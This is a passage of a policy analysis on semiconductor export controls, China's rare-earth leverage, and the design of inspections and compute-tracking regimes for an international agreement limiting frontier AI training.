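Trade figures suggest that licensing alone can cause severe shortages. China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, roughly a quarter of the year-earlier amount, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Exports recovered to about 3,190 tonnes in June as officials approved more licenses. The ban on antimony was easier to evade. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after the ban, apparently because some Chinese material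 was arriving through those countries.

The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Mineral controls had a much larger political effect, since China's rare-earth restrictions helped persuade Washington to give up the software controls and the Affiliates Rule. China did not have to stop AI chip production abroad to win either concession. Advanced logic dies are mostly silicon, and the pressure came largely from carmakers and other manufacturers.

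Some of this pressure would be cheap to reduce. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year stockpile would cost:

2 × 20,000 kilograms × $1,000 = $40 million

This would not replace the gallium that arrives inside imported wafers and components. Magnets are harder to stockpile because manufacturers need many different shapes and grades, so the longer-term solution is to build refineries and magnet factories outside China.

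Japan has been slow to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. China suspended exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan has since had only mixed success in finding a way around that dependence, according to Fortune (2024). When China threatened retaliation over chip-tool controls in 2024, Japanese officials worried about Toyota's supplies. The United States was then working with Japan on a plan to secure minerals. Such a plan may do more to keep Japan's support than a threat against Tokyo Electron, because it addresses Japan's fear of losing supplies.

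### Speed against agreement

Supporters of unilateral action, including AI Frontiers, argue that consulting supplier countries warns the target. Their best evidence is Chinese companies' memory purchases before the 2024 ban. Sales of chipmaking tools are a second example. Japan and the Netherlands took nine to eleven months to bring in their own controls after the American rules of October 2022, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Stockpiling does not explain all of that increase, because some of it came from old orders that ASML could finally fill.

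Opponents expect unilateral controls to move business elsewhere. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that such controls encourage China to develop its own tools and buy from third countries, which weakens American companies. The policy analyst Greg Allen says in ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that controls must be multilateral because other countries will otherwise fill the gap.

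That gap-filling is also an argument for extending American law to foreign companies. In 2024 SemiAnalysis suggested controlling foreign tools with any American content. But it estimated that American companies supplied more than half of the equipment going to Huawei, SMIC and CXMT from outside China, so Washington could have blocked much of it without any ally's help.

A simple example shows how the choice depends on time. Suppose China buys 100 foreign tools a month. A purely American ban blocks 50 of them, but other countries replace half of those, so the net reduction is 25 a month. A joint ban blocks 90 a month but takes a year to negotiate, during which China buys 50 extra tools a month:

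| Approach | Net reduction after 18 months | Net reduction after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| American companies only, at once | 450 | 900 |
| Joint ban after a year | −60 | 1,560 |
| American law applied to allied companies, at once | 1,620 | 3,240 |

With these invented numbers, the joint ban overtakes the US-only ban after about 26 months. The third approach looks best throughout, but only if allied companies obey and their governments do not retaliate.

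Coercion also gives suppliers a reason to remove American parts. The December 2024 rule would still apply to their machines, which would contain chips made with American tools, but it would be harder to enforce because Washington could no longer stop a company's production by withholding parts. Replacements for the most specialized parts would take years to design and test, so a quick ban would bring benefits before Washington lost this leverage.

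CSIS warns that every reduction in exports leaves the United States with less influence over China. It reports that China now requires chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but has given Samsung and SK Hynix temporary waivers for foreign lithography machines at their Chinese plants. Chinese suppliers meet only about 1% of the country's lithography needs. China is replacing foreign tools even where it can still buy them, which weakens the case for selling more to keep it dependent. But it still depends on foreign lithography enough to give the Netherlands and the United States time to negotiate.

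The United States may be less able to negotiate than it was. According to CSIS, many of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) staff who worked out earlier agreements have left, and the bureau has cut back its contact with foreign governments. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Getting Japan to match a US rule requires a team that knows Japanese export law and Tokyo Electron's product list, expertise that isn't needed to draft the rule in Washington.

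As a compromise, Washington could impose controls without notice but give allies a short exemption that expires unless they adopt controls of their own. The exemption could cap each company's shipments at their recent average to prevent a rush of orders. Washington could also help allied companies find other customers, as AI Frontiers suggests for Tokyo Electron. This is easier while memory is scarce, because manufacturers outside China are buying equipment to expand.

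## Combining control points in an international agreement

No single control point shows inspectors everything they need to know about a country's AI development. Counting accelerators at a packaging plant misses those sold years ago, and a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what its accelerators are computing. An agreement to limit frontier AI would therefore have to combine several control points, and a country that wanted to cheat would look for whatever they all missed.

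### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three jobs. Inspectors have to make sure that new accelerators go only to monitored sites, find existing accelerators that nobody declared, and check that declared accelerators are used within the rules. The inputs differ in which jobs they can help with:

| Input | Tracking new accelerators | Finding hidden ones | Checking declared ones |
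|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Strong, because few companies make it | Weak, though old sales records may show a gap | No help |
| Packaging | Strong, because inspectors can count each unit | Weak, though old shipment records may show a gap | Some help, if serial numbers identify the units on site |
| Lithography machines | Some help, because machine logs limit how many wafers a factory can conceal | No help | No help |
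| Power | Little help | Strong for large sites, poor for small ones | Some help, because meters show how hard a site is working |
| People | Some help, if staff report diverted parts | Often the best source for small sites | Some help, if staff report forbidden work |

If no new accelerators escape tracking, inspectors only have to search for hidden ones once, when a country joins. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new accelerators is feasible, because governments could halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. They also expect declared accelerators to be manageable, since an operator can switch off a whole site. They think finding hidden hardware is the task most likely to fail, because it gets harder as violations require less computing.

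Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept such measures or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Of the eight existing proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would put inspectors in data centers, but only two would restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

### Supply rules in a draft treaty

One of those two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote as treaty text. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto its decisions.

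Inspectors would monitor the production of memory and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each accelerator until it reached a declared data center. The commentary on the draft also suggests monitoring EUV lithography machines. Monitoring only those machines would miss accelerators from SMIC, which uses immersion DUV, but the draft defines chipmaking equipment broadly enough to include both types of machine.

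The terms are stricter for chipmaking tools than for chips. Members could normally sell accelerators to one another, with tracking, but selling tools, even to another member, would require the agreement of the whole Council. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither. Tools are more restricted because an accelerator is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing for many. Without the restriction, a country could join, buy the tools, build its own supply chain and leave. The Council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent members from stockpiling accelerators before they withdrew.

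The production article doesn't specify whether spare parts and maintenance count as transfers of equipment. Negotiators would have to settle that, because servicing keeps a factory productive but also gives outsiders information about its output.

Many of the plants inspectors would visit are in places without a vote on the initial Council, including South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan is especially difficult because China claims it. The draft cites the precedent of the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

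For existing hardware, an appendix sets deadlines that depend on how quickly a cluster could complete a banned training run:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines for all but the largest clusters fall at about the time a violation becomes possible. But the treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, which conflicts with the two years the appendix allows for the smallest. The longer period is more realistic because, according to the commentary, clusters of fewer than 100 accelerators may be quite difficult to find.

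### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues compare six verification methods, which they call layers. They consider only projects that use thousands of accelerators for months, so their inspectors would cover far fewer sites than the draft's.

Security features inside the accelerators could provide the most detail by signing a record of the code and data behind each result. But the country under inspection may have designed or made the chips, and hardware flaws usually can't be fixed later. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

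Two other layers use separate devices, network taps and sensors. The taps would record data passing between accelerators and compare it with the work the operator declared, though the best versions would require new networking hardware. The sensors would measure power use and other physical signals, while inspectors reran random parts of a declared training run on computers they trusted. Sensors are easier to add to existing sites than taps but less precise, and covering every accelerator could take millions of them.

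The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. They would also support the technical layers, because a country would need people to tamper with chips or sensors.

Ansari argues that verification hardware only needs to make tampering visible, which is easier than making it impossible. The H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's low-level software.

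Stronger checks against one way of cheating don't make up for weak checks against another. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting misuse of declared accelerators and a 90% chance of catching diverted new ones, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. A cheating government would choose the hidden site. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding it would together have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). But a government that intimidated its staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so those two methods wouldn't be fully independent.

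### How the errors change over time

Suppose a country joins an agreement, and sales records and smuggling estimates suggest it has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors count 1.4 million at declared sites. The other 100,000 could be hidden or broken, or the estimate could be wrong. The real uncertainty could be much larger. *An International Agreement* estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

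The country then adds 1 million H100-equivalents a year. One team counts them as they leave the packaging plants, and another counts them on arrival at declared data centers. If each team has a 20% chance of missing a diversion, both will miss it only 4% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent.

Suppose 0.5% of each year's production still escapes, and a fifth of the hidden accelerators stop working each year. If the original 100,000 really are hidden, the totals are roughly:

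| Years after joining | Left from the original 100,000 | Escaped since joining and still working | Total hidden | Equivalent at entry if compute needs fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 | 255,000 |
| 3 | 51,000 | 12,000 | 63,000 | 1.7 million |
| 5 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 50,000 | 12 million |

The original gap shrinks every year, but the stock of working accelerators leaked from new production does not, and it eventually levels off at about 25,000. The last column, which matters most for safety, shows how much hardware would have been needed at entry to train an equally capable model. In this example, the hidden accelerators become less dangerous over the five years only if better training methods reduce compute needs by less than about 13% a year.

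Power checks address a different error: extra accelerators inside declared buildings. If inspectors can predict a site's power use to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 declared accelerators could hide about 5,000 more, and twenty such sites could hide 100,000. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove this error if inspectors still don't know how much power the declared work should use. Meters are therefore useful for continuous monitoring and for deciding when to visit, but inspectors would still have to go inside and count the accelerators. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

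### How governments could lose control

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today, the same result two years later would take about 1,100 at the low estimate and about three at the high one. The run would fit under the draft's 16-H100 limit after about six years at the low estimate and about 19 months at the high one.

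A range this wide makes it hard to set a limit that will last. The draft relies on the low estimate, but progress can come in jumps. Researchers estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of seven. The draft would restrict research for this reason, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need to restrict research too.

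Developers are also learning to spread training over many small sites. Matching 10,000 H100s with clusters of 16 would take 625 sites and about $310 million of accelerators. The draft would count clusters working together as one, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected. The draft also limits each undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which makes it harder to train a large model in pieces. At 16 bytes per weight, this memory is enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights.

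Barnett also sees wider chip production as a danger, but he thinks it is easier to prevent than the spread of existing accelerators because new manufacturing processes usually take decades to mature.

Models that can do serious harm on a few accelerators are a harder problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they could just fit in the memory of a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Also, nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

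The draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 these didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption now looks wrong, because METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would have to include monitoring of how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

Barnett considers falling compute needs and dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, but thinks a refusal to accept inspectors is reversible because leaders can change their minds. These are his judgments, and he helped write the draft agreement, so the two works are not independent. But Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defenses before others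 catch up. That aim is more realistic than a halt lasting decades, unless restrictions on research prove very effective.

### Would governments accept the inspections?

The draft would require intrusive monitoring even of fairly small projects. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A university lab in California could reach that threshold in about a week with 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could review the run's code and data but could not take data away. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology.

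Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on computers that both sides have secured and that release only the results. This could protect trade secrets, but much of the technology is unfinished. Limiting inspections to projects with thousands of accelerators would also protect more people's privacy, although the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient.

The number of sites is less of an obstacle. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which is comparable to the estimated number of data centers above 10 megawatts. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

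Military sites are harder to inspect, because a government may refuse access even if it has nothing to hide. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But acceptance can be slow. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. Earlier Soviet objections to inspections had held up arms control, and the agreements of that period relied on satellites and other intelligence.

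The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a possible compromise. Inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, departing vehicles, but couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could similarly count the accelerators arriving without seeing what they computed. The count would limit the size of a secret project but wouldn't rule one out, since 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

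### Export controls and China's reasons to join

Export controls may make China less willing to accept inspections. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American chip controls have already affected cooperation on AI. Belfield gives Chinese objections to the controls as one reason an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China.

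Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would make access to chips a reward for following agreed safety and security practices. Countries could buy large quantities of advanced accelerators if inspectors found that they complied. A country that broke the rules would lose access to new generations, and its existing accelerators would soon be out of date. Belfield acknowledges that countries without access might resent the arrangement, and that it would give them reasons to smuggle chips or make their own.

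The draft agreement would also give China easier access to foreign accelerators. But the United States could still veto sales of chipmaking tools to China, and the research restrictions would cover improvements in making AI chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a promise to stay behind in chipmaking while foreign inspectors count what they have. China could veto tool sales too, but a freeze would hurt it more because it depends more on foreign equipment. Guaranteed supplies of accelerators and spare parts might make the bargain more attractive, though China would have to trust that a later American president would honor it.

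Existing diplomacy is far from such a bargain. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The plan also includes a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

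These steps resemble the early stages in the draft, when governments would build trust through joint declarations and secure communications. The draft's next steps include a confidential exchange of data center locations and capacities. For the largest sites, this would reveal little that satellite images don't already show, and each government could test the other's honesty before admitting inspectors.
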